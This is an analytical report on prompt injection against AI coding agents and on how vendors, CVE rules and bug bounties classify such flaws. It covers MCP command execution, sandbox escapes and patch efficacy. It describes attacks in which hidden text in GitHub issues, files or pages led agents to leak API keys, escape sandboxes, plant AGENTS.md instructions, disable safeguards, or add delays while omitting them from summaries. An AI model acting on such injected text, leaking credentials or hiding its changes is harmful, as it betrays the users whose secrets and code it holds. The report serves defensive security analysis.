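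The vendors also have a reasonable case. No known change to a prompt or a model guarantees that injected text will fail, so a vendor that announced a fix for prompt injection would be misleading its customers. Warning them that a product is unsafe on untrusted input may protect them better. The project's owner also controls much of the exposure. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork (someone else's copy of the project), and Anthropic's sample setup uses a trigger covered by that default. A stranger could reach the keys through Claude Code Security Review only if the owner had chosen a more permissive setup. Guan acknowledges the default and notes that such setups exist. A team that reviews only its own members' code would get most of the product's benefit without encountering a hostile pull request.

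The defence that an agent is meant only for trusted content suits Anthropic better than Google or GitHub. Answering issues from the public is an ordinary use of Google's agent, so this restriction would remove much of its purpose. At GitHub, a maintainer did choose to assign the issue to Copilot, but without seeing the hidden instructions. Vendors can make instructions harder to hide. Anthropic's general GitHub harness strips out HTML comments, invisible characters and several other hiding places before the model reads the text, although Anthropic warns that new ways around this may appear. Stripping would not have removed the instructions in the attack on Claude Code Security Review, because they were visible in the title.

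The Next Web offers another explanation for the vendors' silence, which is that there is no established framework for disclosing such flaws. It describes them as emergent behaviours of the model rather than faults in the code. That description only partly fits the Copilot attack. The model did follow a hidden instruction, but the filter, scanner and firewall that also failed were ordinary software, and their developers could have described those failures in an ordinary advisory. The view that some harms are inherent to the product has spread well beyond these three companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study by Piao, Li and Woods of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes a version of it in its title.

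### A dispute over MCP's local servers

A second dispute about intended behaviour arose the same week, this time over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An application can connect to an MCP server on another machine or start one locally. It starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the new program through standard input and output, a method called the STDIO transport.

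OX Security, which sells software security tools, objected that the command can be anything. According to its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, developers are meant to write a fixed command that starts a known server. But if an application lets users fill in the command, the official MCP code will run whatever they type. If the command doesn't start a working server, the application receives an error only after the command has run. An attacker who can reach that field can take over the machine and obtain any API keys on it.

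OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and placed a harmless test server in nine of eleven public MCP directories. The 150 million figure in the title counts downloads of software packages, not exposed users, and the 200,000 figure is an estimate of vulnerable installations. The firm found a little over 7,000 publicly reachable servers.

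In most of these attacks, a web form or network request passed a stranger's text to a command line, a familiar kind of attack that doesn't involve prompt injection. The most relevant exception is Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in a web page led the agent to add a new server to its own MCP configuration file, and the editor immediately ran the command for that server. OX Security tested several coding tools and found that only Windsurf let the attack succeed without approval or any other action from the user.

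Anthropic declined to change the protocol, but its exact words are hard to establish because every quotation comes through OX Security. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, quotes a longer reply. In it, Anthropic describes running the command as an explicit part of how these servers work and says "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes the "secure default" description to OX Security and treats "expected" as the only word Anthropic put on the record.

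ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a different reply, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". The reason given is that the user has to approve "the file change". The official MCP code does not change files or ask for approval, so this reply most likely concerns coding tools that edit a configuration file, not the protocol itself. None of the quoted replies from Anthropic contains the words "by design", which appear in many accounts of the dispute, though they fairly paraphrase "an explicit part of how" the servers work. Cursor, another code editor, did use the phrase, and added that the user must click to accept the edit.

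Other projects gave similar answers. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, told OX Security that application authors are responsible for checking input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, replied that the specification requires starting a program. flyingpenguin takes this agreement as a sign of shallow thinking across the industry. The agreement is weak evidence either way, because these projects all implement the same specification and would probably describe it similarly.

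### Who should close the gap?

The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the function at issue is meant to start local programs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the transport "is not a sandbox". OX Security's own example of bad practice is an application that passes a user's text into the command field. The standard tools for launching programs in most languages would be just as dangerous if a developer used them that way. In VentureBeat's summary, Anthropic's strongest technical reply is that cleaning the input would either break the transport or move the harmful part one layer down.

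Both sides can cite Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, as evidence. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security got past both measures in one step because one of the allowed programs can itself run other commands. OX Security and flyingpenguin conclude that developers cannot be left to handle the problem alone. But one fix that OX Security wants from Anthropic is a list of allowed commands in the official code, and Flowise had such a list. The example therefore also counts against that proposal and supports Anthropic's claim that filtering moves the problem elsewhere.

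Two of OX Security's other proposals avoid this weakness. In one, developers would define complete commands in advance and let users choose only among them. In the other, the official code would refuse to run a command that comes from a user unless the developer had set an option whose name makes the danger plain. A careless developer could still set that option, but its name would make the risk visible as they wrote the code. The main drawback is that existing programs would need updating. Anthropic decided against both proposals, which makes the exposure a design trade-off. After the report, Anthropic changed its guidance to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution", which tells developers about the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

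Applications built on the protocol can have bugs of their own. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many language models, had one that let a user's configuration run commands on its server, and LiteLLM patched it. The Hacker News lists eleven affected products with CVEs and marks three as patched, but the design they share received no CVE. OX Security objects to this, arguing that handing responsibility for the risk to implementers "just obscures who created it". The objection has some force, since many separate teams made the same mistake with the same function. Still, the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the product, because an application can have a bug even when the component underneath it works as its developers intended.

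SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's own MCP installation was an exception in OX Security's tests, and cites this as proof that an implementer can put a check in front of the command. If so, the exposure is not inherent in local MCP servers. Anthropic and OX Security disagree about whether one team should build that check into the official code or thousands of teams should each build their own.

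## When does a report count as a vulnerability?

Anthropic rated its Comment and Control flaw critical, but the flaw received no CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. Whether a flaw gets a CVE depends only partly on its severity. Companies have separate rules for paying people who report flaws, so a report can earn a bounty without leading to a CVE.

### The CVE Program's test

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also refers to conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, an agent vendor that never promised to protect a key from injected text may still have a vulnerability if users could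 reasonably expect the product to keep the key secret.

Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. A stranger's issue that makes a sorting agent write its comment in rhyme compromises nothing the agent was protecting, but one that makes the agent publish an API key breaches confidentiality.

The test is harder to apply when exposure depends on settings. Insecure defaults should normally count as vulnerabilities, especially if their effects are surprising or poorly documented, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. Anthropic could use this rule to defend Claude Code Security Review, because strangers' pull requests reached the keys only when an owner had changed GitHub's default. That defence is weaker for the unrestricted tools that Guan found, because they came with the product.

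The August revision also clarified that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Copilot's secret scanner looked for known formats, so encoding a token to avoid it probably does not count. By the same reasoning, neither would getting past a model's training to resist injection. The failure of Copilot's environment filter is harder for GitHub to dismiss, because it could count as a specific flaw.

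Two further rules are reasons not to refuse a CVE just because the flaw involves prompt injection. An assigner must not base its decision solely on the type of technology (artificial intelligence is a listed example), and it should assign a CVE whether or not a fix is available.

### Who assigns the identifiers

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVEs, and many of them are vendors that cover their own products. Such a vendor decides first whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a CVE or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is not yet public, a reporter who disagrees with the vendor's finding of no vulnerability must use a dispute procedure.

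A vendor therefore controls the first decision and usually the wording of the record, but it has no final veto. That was already true when Guan published in April 2026, so the three vendors' silence did not have to settle the matter. Under the rules, other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule covers a finding that one does not exist.

Microsoft, Google and GitHub have been CNAs for years. OpenAI was one by November 2025, when it published its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, but not in its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. It assigns none for misconfigurations or "informational findings". Under such a policy, the first label a report receives can affect whether it gets a CVE. GitHub, for example, initially closed the Copilot report as "Informative". OpenAI's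 approach to servers also seems to conflict with the ban on deciding by technology alone, which explicitly includes cloud services, although the word "generally" allows for exceptions.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is a Root. On 6 August it announced that NATO's communications agency and AISLE, an AI security company, had joined the CNAs it supervises (ENISA, 2026). According to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA* (2026), AISLE could at first assign CVEs only for its own products. On 26 August its role grew to include flaws it discovers in other organisations' software, if no other CNA covers them. AISLE still cannot use this role to overrule OpenAI about an OpenAI product.

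The same limit applies in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Participants may not assign a CVE for a product whose vendor is a CNA. For other products, they must give the vendor 72 hours to arrange one. The pilot could bring many more AI-discovered flaws into the CVE system, but GitHub or OpenAI would still decide first whether an attack on Copilot or ChatGPT warrants a CVE.

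### CWE-1427 and OWASP's entry

A CVE record identifies a flaw in a particular product. It has to state the flaw's type or cause, preferably using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions.

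The name follows the catalogue's entry for SQL injection, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. David C's objection to the comparison applies here, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. The word "improper" implies that the text can be properly neutralised, which is the point in dispute.

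Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* notes that prompt injection is among the top risks in the 2025 guidance for language model applications from OWASP, a security non-profit. In its entry on prompt injection, LLM01, OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists and advises developers to limit the damage, partly by handling API tokens in ordinary code rather than giving them to the model. OWASP's list describes categories of risk, so including prompt injection does not establish that any particular product has a vulnerability.

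### Scoring an attack that sometimes fails

*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, from the security company Tenable, describes a file whose name contained instructions for an AI assistant. Copilot Chat added the filename to the user's prompt, and the model followed the instructions. Tenable rated the flaw Medium and reported that the method "was not successful on every attempt".

CVSS has no field for a success rate. The nearest equivalent in version 3.1 is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

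Suppose a stranger's issue sometimes makes an agent post its API key. The attack works over a network and needs no special privileges or action by a user. It causes a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage. For an attack like this, the base score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

- **Impact** is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60.
- **Exploitability** is 8.22 × 0.85 × *C* × 0.85 × 0.85, where *C* is 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high. The result is about 3.89 or 2.22.

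The total is therefore 7.5 (High) or 5.9 (Medium), depending on how the analyst judges complexity. The calculation does not distinguish an attack that works 40% of the time from one that works 4%.

If an attacker can keep opening issues, the analyst has good reason to rate attack complexity as low. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. CVSS 4.0 has a separate metric for attacks that may need several attempts, but it also has only two settings.

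Apart from reliability, CVSS handles credential theft fairly well. In *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, considers CVSS suitable for an injection that makes a customer service chatbot return another customer's order, because that customer has lost confidentiality. It considers CVSS unsuitable for biased or misleading answers, which can cause harm without any technical breach. Stealing an API key is like the first case because it is also a loss of confidentiality.

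### What the bounty programmes accept

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws, vary in scope. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers its consumer assistant, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has separate rules for its coding products. OpenAI (2026) launched a programme for safety problems in March, alongside its older one for security flaws. Anthropic set out its current policy in May 2026. Google started a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the definition of the programme's most serious category.

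| Company | Injection alone | Injection with demonstrated harm | Operative words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | No | Yes, if it affects someone else | Excludes attacks that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker" |
| Google | Unclear | Yes | "attacks that modify the state of the victim's account or data" |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, if it is reliable enough | "performing a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information" |
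| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" |
| GitHub | No | Yes | "only when they demonstrate a concrete security impact" |

Microsoft has the most explicit severity scale for AI systems. In the 2024 version, an injection is Critical if it steals another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the user has to click something. An injection that only influences the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft's security bounty does not cover. The bounty pays up to $8,000 for the category that includes prompt injection, compared with $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest applicable award, so a researcher can earn more by showing what the injection made possible. Microsoft also reserves the right to refuse classes of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad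 mitigations", which could exclude much of prompt injection.

Google's reward programme offers up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its flagship products, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek. TechRadar also lists prompt injection among the programme's vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether injection without further harm would qualify. Google might hesitate to accept such reports because its earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, described abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", in contrast to vulnerabilities that need a fix.

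OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of third-party prompt injection even if they do not "meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". A payment from the programme is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI considers the flaw a vulnerability. The programme also requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it would exclude the attack in the CVSS example, which succeeds 20% of the time and would probably yield the key within ten attempts.

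Anthropic treats "model content and responses" as out of scope for vulnerability reports. This includes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its vendor's rules. A theft by prompt injection involves a model's response, which is out of scope, but may also involve a flaw in the harness, which is in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't settle whether such a theft counts, since its examples are conventional flaws such as SQL injection and privilege escalation. Anthropic has nevertheless patched several harness flaws that researchers exploited through prompt injection.

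Other parts of Anthropic's policy are clearer about who bears the risk. A user who lets Claude Code edit files without approval is responsible if other software then runs those files. Flaws in Anthropic's GitHub Actions count as "non-core" unless they affect a core asset. A report that leads only to a security warning in the documentation may earn $100, the same amount Guan received.

### GitHub and the user's decision to trust

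GitHub's rules are the most detailed on agents. For the Copilot coding agent, an eligible report shows the agent reaching "a repository, secret, or network resource outside ...". It's uncertain whether Guan's attack would qualify. The stolen credentials were on the machine where the agent was working, so GitHub could regard them as part of what the agent was assigned. Guan could reply that the filter was meant to exclude them.

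The rules for GitHub's MCP server are stricter. The server acts with the user's token, and a report must show that it returned data or performed an action that the token should not allow. If a malicious GitHub issue leads an agent to copy a private file that the user is entitled to read, the report does not qualify, because the server stayed within the token's permissions. The rule therefore excludes this kind of attack, known as the confused deputy problem, from the server's responsibilities.

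In May 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* gave a general reason for such exclusions. If an injection arrives through "content the user chose to feed to an AI tool", GitHub holds that "the user decided to trust that content". That is reasonable when someone downloads an unknown project and asks an assistant to run it. It applies much less well when an agent starts automatically on every new issue, because no person has read the issue or decided to trust it. In its own Copilot rules, GitHub describes what the agent reads as "untrusted input".

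### Does an identifier help without a complete fix?

Many projects keep their tools at a particular version so that updates don't break anything. Guan argues, according to The Next Web, that a CVE would alert projects still running an old, vulnerable version. The CVE rules support his argument, since a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if people other than the vendor need to act or assess the risk. Even without a patch, owners of the affected workflows could restrict who starts the agent or remove unneeded secrets.

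The case against assigning CVE records to prompt injection is that these records work best when a new version fixes the flaw. If every version of an agent remains open to some form of injection, an alert for injection in general would never clear, and administrators would learn to ignore it. Version numbers may also fail to identify the relevant component, such as the model. Tenable tested version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat with Claude Sonnet 4, and the same version might behave differently with another model. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems makes their flaws harder to classify, report and repair.

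Assigning a new CVE identifier to every successful phrasing of an injection would also add to the CVE workload without showing administrators what to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

These objections are strong against a CVE for prompt injection as a class, but much weaker against a CVE for a harness that leaves a key where a hijacked model can read it. The second flaw has a definite location, and a vendor can fix it by moving the key, even if strangers can still mislead the model. Microsoft's file-reading flaw and the Copilot leak both fit this description.

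The CVE Program's rules for shared designs draw a similar line. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality, each vulnerable implementation gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, one CVE covers them all. This rule supports Anthropic's position on MCP's local servers, because a developer can use the transport safely by fixing the command in advance. That would explain why the applications have separate CVEs and the protocol has none. The rule supports Guan's position on agents, because if an agent can do its job without access to the key, each product that leaves the key exposed has its own flaw.

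People will still disagree about how to count those flaws. The rules call for separate identifiers when vulnerabilities are "Independently Fixable", a test that Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* calls too vague to be useful. The Copilot leak got past a filter, a scanner and a firewall, so it could count as one flaw or several. When a CNA is unsure of the number, it should assign a single CVE. If it still can't decide after a good-faith effort whether a vulnerability exists, it should "err on the side of assignment".

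## What have patches fixed?

If these thefts come from ordinary bugs, each patch should remove one, and attackers should have more trouble finding others. In 2026, researchers tried new attacks on several agents that vendors had already patched. Some patches stopped an attack completely, while others failed when someone tried a different command.

### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own projects

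Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the entry point was a single GitHub issue from a stranger.

Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors could not blame a user's configuration, because all three agents were running with default settings. Anthropic had responded to Comment and Control partly by saying that its review product was meant for trusted pull requests. That kind of response is much less convincing when a vendor's own project accepts issues from the public.

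Claude Code's harness ran each command through 23 checks meant to catch hidden commands. One Git option passed because the checker treated its value as harmless text, but Git treated the value as the path to a program and ran that program. Meged could then run any code on the machine and steal Anthropic and GitHub credentials.

After Anthropic removed the model's access to the command line, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically, and finally through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the last attack, according to SC Media, the agent encoded data in requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Each download changes a public count, so an agent that can only fetch files can still send data out. Anthropic released several patches along the way and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.

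Each attack relied on a different defect, so the patches worked in the sense that Meged had to find a new one each time. But an issue could still direct the model, and the model still had access to the credentials, so each new defect led to the same kind of theft. Three rounds on one product are too few to show whether such defects are running out. Web browsers also need repeated security patches, and few people conclude from this that browsers can't be fixed.

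Google's harness removed secrets from the environment of the commands Gemini CLI ran, but a command could still read them from its parent process. Google rated the flaw, CVE-2026-12537, at 10.0, the highest CVSS score. Google had responded to Comment and Control with a warning in the prompt and no CVE. In response to Meged's finding, Google changed what the agent trusts when it runs unattended. Underhill calls this a breaking change, meaning some existing setups may stop working until their owners adjust them.

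The Codex attack used two runs of the agent in the same working folder. In the first run, the attacker's text led the agent to write new instructions into AGENTS.md, the file from which Codex takes project instructions. The second run had more privileges and loaded those instructions as if they came from the project. The attack didn't require either run to malfunction, because the agent was allowed to write files in the first and was supposed to follow AGENTS.md in the second. The exposure therefore came from the workflow's design, and OpenAI removed it by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs.

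That change protects OpenAI's repository, but other organisations may also run the agent twice in one folder. OpenAI has documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input, which helps only those who read the warning and change their workflows. Attackers can also target the file through software libraries. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised library that detected when it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md, which told the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summary. Isolating jobs would not stop this attack if the library and the agent ran in the same job.

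Meged sees one fault behind all three cases. The product marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component relies on that mark to do something more powerful. Meged advises security teams to "read the defaults, not the documentation" and to trace every such mark forward through the system.

### Depi's chain against Codex

In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi published another attack on the Codex repository in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. They write that the flaw let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for OpenAI's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

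The attack began with a workflow that labelled new issues. It put each issue's title and text straight into the prompt for Codex, and any GitHub user could start it. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, describes the steps that followed:

1. A disguised instruction in an issue led Codex to run shell commands inside a Linux sandbox.
2. The commands used a debugging channel in a shared temporary folder to read the memory of GitHub's runner software, outside the sandbox. They found two tokens there.
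3. The tokens would let an attacker plant a file in the cache of a more privileged build workflow, which would run the file during testing.
4. The attacker would then create a fake release. When a maintainer deleted it, a prepared workflow would start and obtain a temporary identity token that npm accepts for publishing.

Depi demonstrated the first two steps in its own test environment. It did not publish a malicious version of Codex, and there is no sign that anyone else did. GitHub had restricted cache writes by untrusted workflows in June 2026, so the third step would depend on the workflow's exact permissions. Depi's claim of control over the pipeline therefore goes further than its demonstration. The evidence for the token theft is stronger, but there is some doubt about whether it would have worked in OpenAI's repository, because Depi's sandbox setting let the agent write to its working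 folder and OpenAI's public configuration was read-only.

The third step resembles the attack on Cline, in which a sorting agent shared a cache with a release workflow. Khan had warned that Cline's nightly publishing credentials gave the same access as its production ones. OpenAI's project did not need a stored npm token that a thief could copy, because npm's trusted publishing system issues a temporary token to an approved workflow. Depi's proposed attack would have taken over such a workflow to get the temporary token.

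The stolen GitHub tokens were missing from the agent's own environment but present in another process on the same machine, as in the earlier cases of Anthropic's GitHub harness, Copilot and Gemini CLI. A patch that removes the tokens from one more process still leaves them elsewhere on that machine.

OpenAI made a larger change, replacing the agent in the labelling workflow with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands. A stranger can still trick the model into choosing the wrong label, but the model can no longer run anything on the machine. Labelling did not require a command line, so the project gave up little or nothing.

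OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000, and the final amount was still under review in mid-November. It published neither a CVE nor a severity score for the chain. Codex users had nothing to install because the fix was in OpenAI's own workflow, but anyone who had copied the old workflow would still need to change it.

### Flaws that need no persuasion

Some attacks on coding agents don't require deceiving a model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) described one in March that could expose the temporary GitHub tokens Codex used. The cause was command injection, a well-known flaw in which a program runs part of its input as a command. Two findings from September show how widespread such conventional flaws are among agents.

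Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how agents install plugins, add-ons that run with the user's permissions. A plugin marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its fingerprint, a string that identifies that exact code. The agent should then install only that version. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code.

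The user does not need to click anything if automatic updates are on, and the model does not need to read anything. The attacker does need control of a repository for a plugin that the victim has installed. AIR Security had earlier reported the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, so this condition is realistic. (The firm sells tools for vetting agent add-ons and promotes them in the same post.)

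A marketplace can block one version of the attack by accepting only code hosts that forbid misleading names, but this does not stop the version that affects Gemini CLI. The agent itself has to compare what it installed with what the marketplace approved. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that by 21 September, Claude Code and Codex had fixes, Copilot had none, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

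The other finding concerns Git, the program that tracks changes to code. One of Git's performance settings contains a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Git reads this setting from a configuration file inside the project folder, so whoever prepares the folder can choose the command. Many agents call Git in the background when they start, to check for changed files.

Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven coding agents on 1 September. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the command runs with the user's privileges, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and another agent, Hermes, it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. According to the security advisory for a third agent, goose, the command executes "before goose ever contacts the model".

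An ordinary download through Git does not copy this configuration file, so the victim has to receive the folder as files, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. This limits the attack, but Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* points out that colleagues and consultants commonly share files this way.

These were ordinary bugs, and the makers of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains code editors had fixed similar flaws years earlier. Three unrelated research groups also found the problem in Codex, and OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day as Manifold's report. But such bugs can return after they are fixed. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from making the dangerous call before the user approved the folder. Manifold found the same behaviour in a version released in June 2026. Anthropic fixed that path within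 a few versions, but on 1 September Manifold could still run a command through a separate review feature.

The durable repair is to override the dangerous setting every time the agent calls Git in the background, since an attacker can use any call that lacks the override. grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, tested the attack on one version of Git in three configurations. The attack worked with the normal settings and with a widely cited protection from 2022, but failed when the call blanked out the dangerous setting.

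### Browsers inside coding tools

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published five flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. Agents use these browsers to preview web applications, read documentation and click through pages. The main cause was excessive permission, as with Plugin4Shell and the Git flaws. Each tool had given its browser powers that an ordinary browser would never allow a web page (Cornelißen, 2026, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*).

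*EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the flaws could be used to run code, steal files and display a false web address. In Visual Studio Code and Codex, one file could read a developer's entire disk, so an attacker could get any credentials stored there without persuading the agent. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reported that neither tool had a patch at publication.

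Some of the attacks involved prompt injection. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that malicious pages could get agents to disable their own safeguards. Restoring a normal browser's limits would stop pages from reading local files directly, but the agent would still read text on the page and might act on it.

### What each fix removed

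The table separates the conventional defect in each case from the injection that reached it.

| Case | Conventional defect | Part played by injection | Effect of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code on GitHub | The checker misread a Git option; approved read commands and downloads could carry data out | An issue directed the model to use them | Removing the command line closed one route, but others remained |
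| Gemini CLI | A command could read secrets in the process that started it | An issue directed the model to run the command | Google narrowed what the agent trusts in unattended runs |
| Codex, two runs | Runs with different privileges shared a folder | An issue led the model to plant instructions for the later run | Isolated jobs closed the route in OpenAI's repository |
| Codex issue labelling | The sandbox left a channel to the runner's memory | An issue directed the model to run commands | Removing the model's tools closed the route |
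| Plugin4Shell | The agent did not check which version it had installed | None | Checking closes the route; two of four agents had a fix by 21 September |
| Git configuration | Background calls obeyed a command in the received folder | None | Overriding the setting closes the route for each call that does so |
| Built-in browsers | Pages had powers that ordinary browsers withhold | None for most; some pages persuaded agents to disable safeguards | Three of the five tools had a fix at publication |

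The strongest fixes do not depend on recognising an attack. A model without access to a command line cannot run a command, however someone words the request. An agent that compares an installed plugin with the approved version will detect a substitution regardless of how the attacker made it. Claude Code's 23 checks were harder to get right because they had to predict how another program would interpret a piece of text.

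Google's fix is harder to judge. It narrows what the agent trusts, which gives an outsider fewer ways to reach the command line. But if a command can still inspect the process that holds the secrets, one new way to reach the command line would be enough to expose them again. Isolating that process from the commands the agent runs would prevent this even if someone hijacked the model.

The bug explanation fully accounts for the two September findings, because their fixes remove the attack without making a model more resistant to manipulation. It only partly accounts for the cases found by Novee and Depi. Developers could repair the defects in those agents, but the injection would still work afterward, and an attacker could use it to look for another defect.

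### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A common patch is to block the command or file used in an attack. This prevents the harm only if the blocklist covers every other way of causing it, and a general command line offers many. After Comment and Control, for example, Anthropic blocked one command, but another ordinary command could read the same information.

Lists of forbidden files have the same weakness. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4* (Cohen, 2026) describes how Cursor's sandbox protected Git's configuration only in its usual location, although Git can also keep it elsewhere. An agent inside the sandbox could create a normal-looking project with its configuration in an unprotected location, and Cursor's own Git software would later act on the configuration there, outside the sandbox.

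A permitted list instead refuses every command that the developer has not named. Both kinds of list will have omissions. When a useful command is missing from a permitted list, the agent fails at part of its job and someone complains, but a dangerous command missing from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. A forbidden list also needs constant updating to cover new commands, which a permitted list blocks by default.

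Permitting a command by name is still not enough if the command can do many things. Claude Code's checker allowed Git, but one of Git's options could start another program. The automatically approved read commands could be used to send secrets out. OX Security exploited the same weakness to get past Flowise's list of permitted programs. A safer list specifies the whole action, including the options and the destination, and leaves the model few choices.

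An issue-sorting agent suits this approach. Suppose the harness only lets it choose one of seven labels for the issue that started it. A hijacked model could still encode secrets in its choice of labels, but each choice would carry at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the model could read a 256-bit key, leaking it would take at least 92 issues. That is slow but possible, since strangers can open many issues. If the agent can also write a free-text comment, it could publish the whole key at once.

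General coding agents are much harder to restrict in this way because they have to build programs, install packages and run tests, all of which can run code that someone else wrote. An attacker who can change a project's tests can run arbitrary code even if the agent is permitted to use only the test command.

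## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

If a coding agent must keep its command line, another option is to change the model. If a model reliably ignored instructions from untrusted sources, most of the attacks on GitHub agents would have failed at the trigger stage, even if later stages had flaws. Vendors train their models to do this, and in 2026 they reported that attack success rates fell steeply from one model to the next. David C and OpenAI both expect prompt injection to remain a problem despite such training.

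### The shared-channel argument

The argument that the weakness is inherent in language models has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel, as a single sequence of tokens.
2. The model has to act on some of what it reads there.
3. No rule that the model always obeys marks which parts of the sequence have authority.

If all three hold, a stranger who can add text to the sequence may always be able to write something the model treats as an order. David C argues along these lines that detecting attacks, marking data and training a model to prioritise instructions are all attempts to "overlay" a distinction on a technology that doesn't have it. The post is inconsistent about how firm the conclusion is. David C writes in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere that there is only "a good chance" it will never be properly mitigated. The argument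 better supports the weaker wording.

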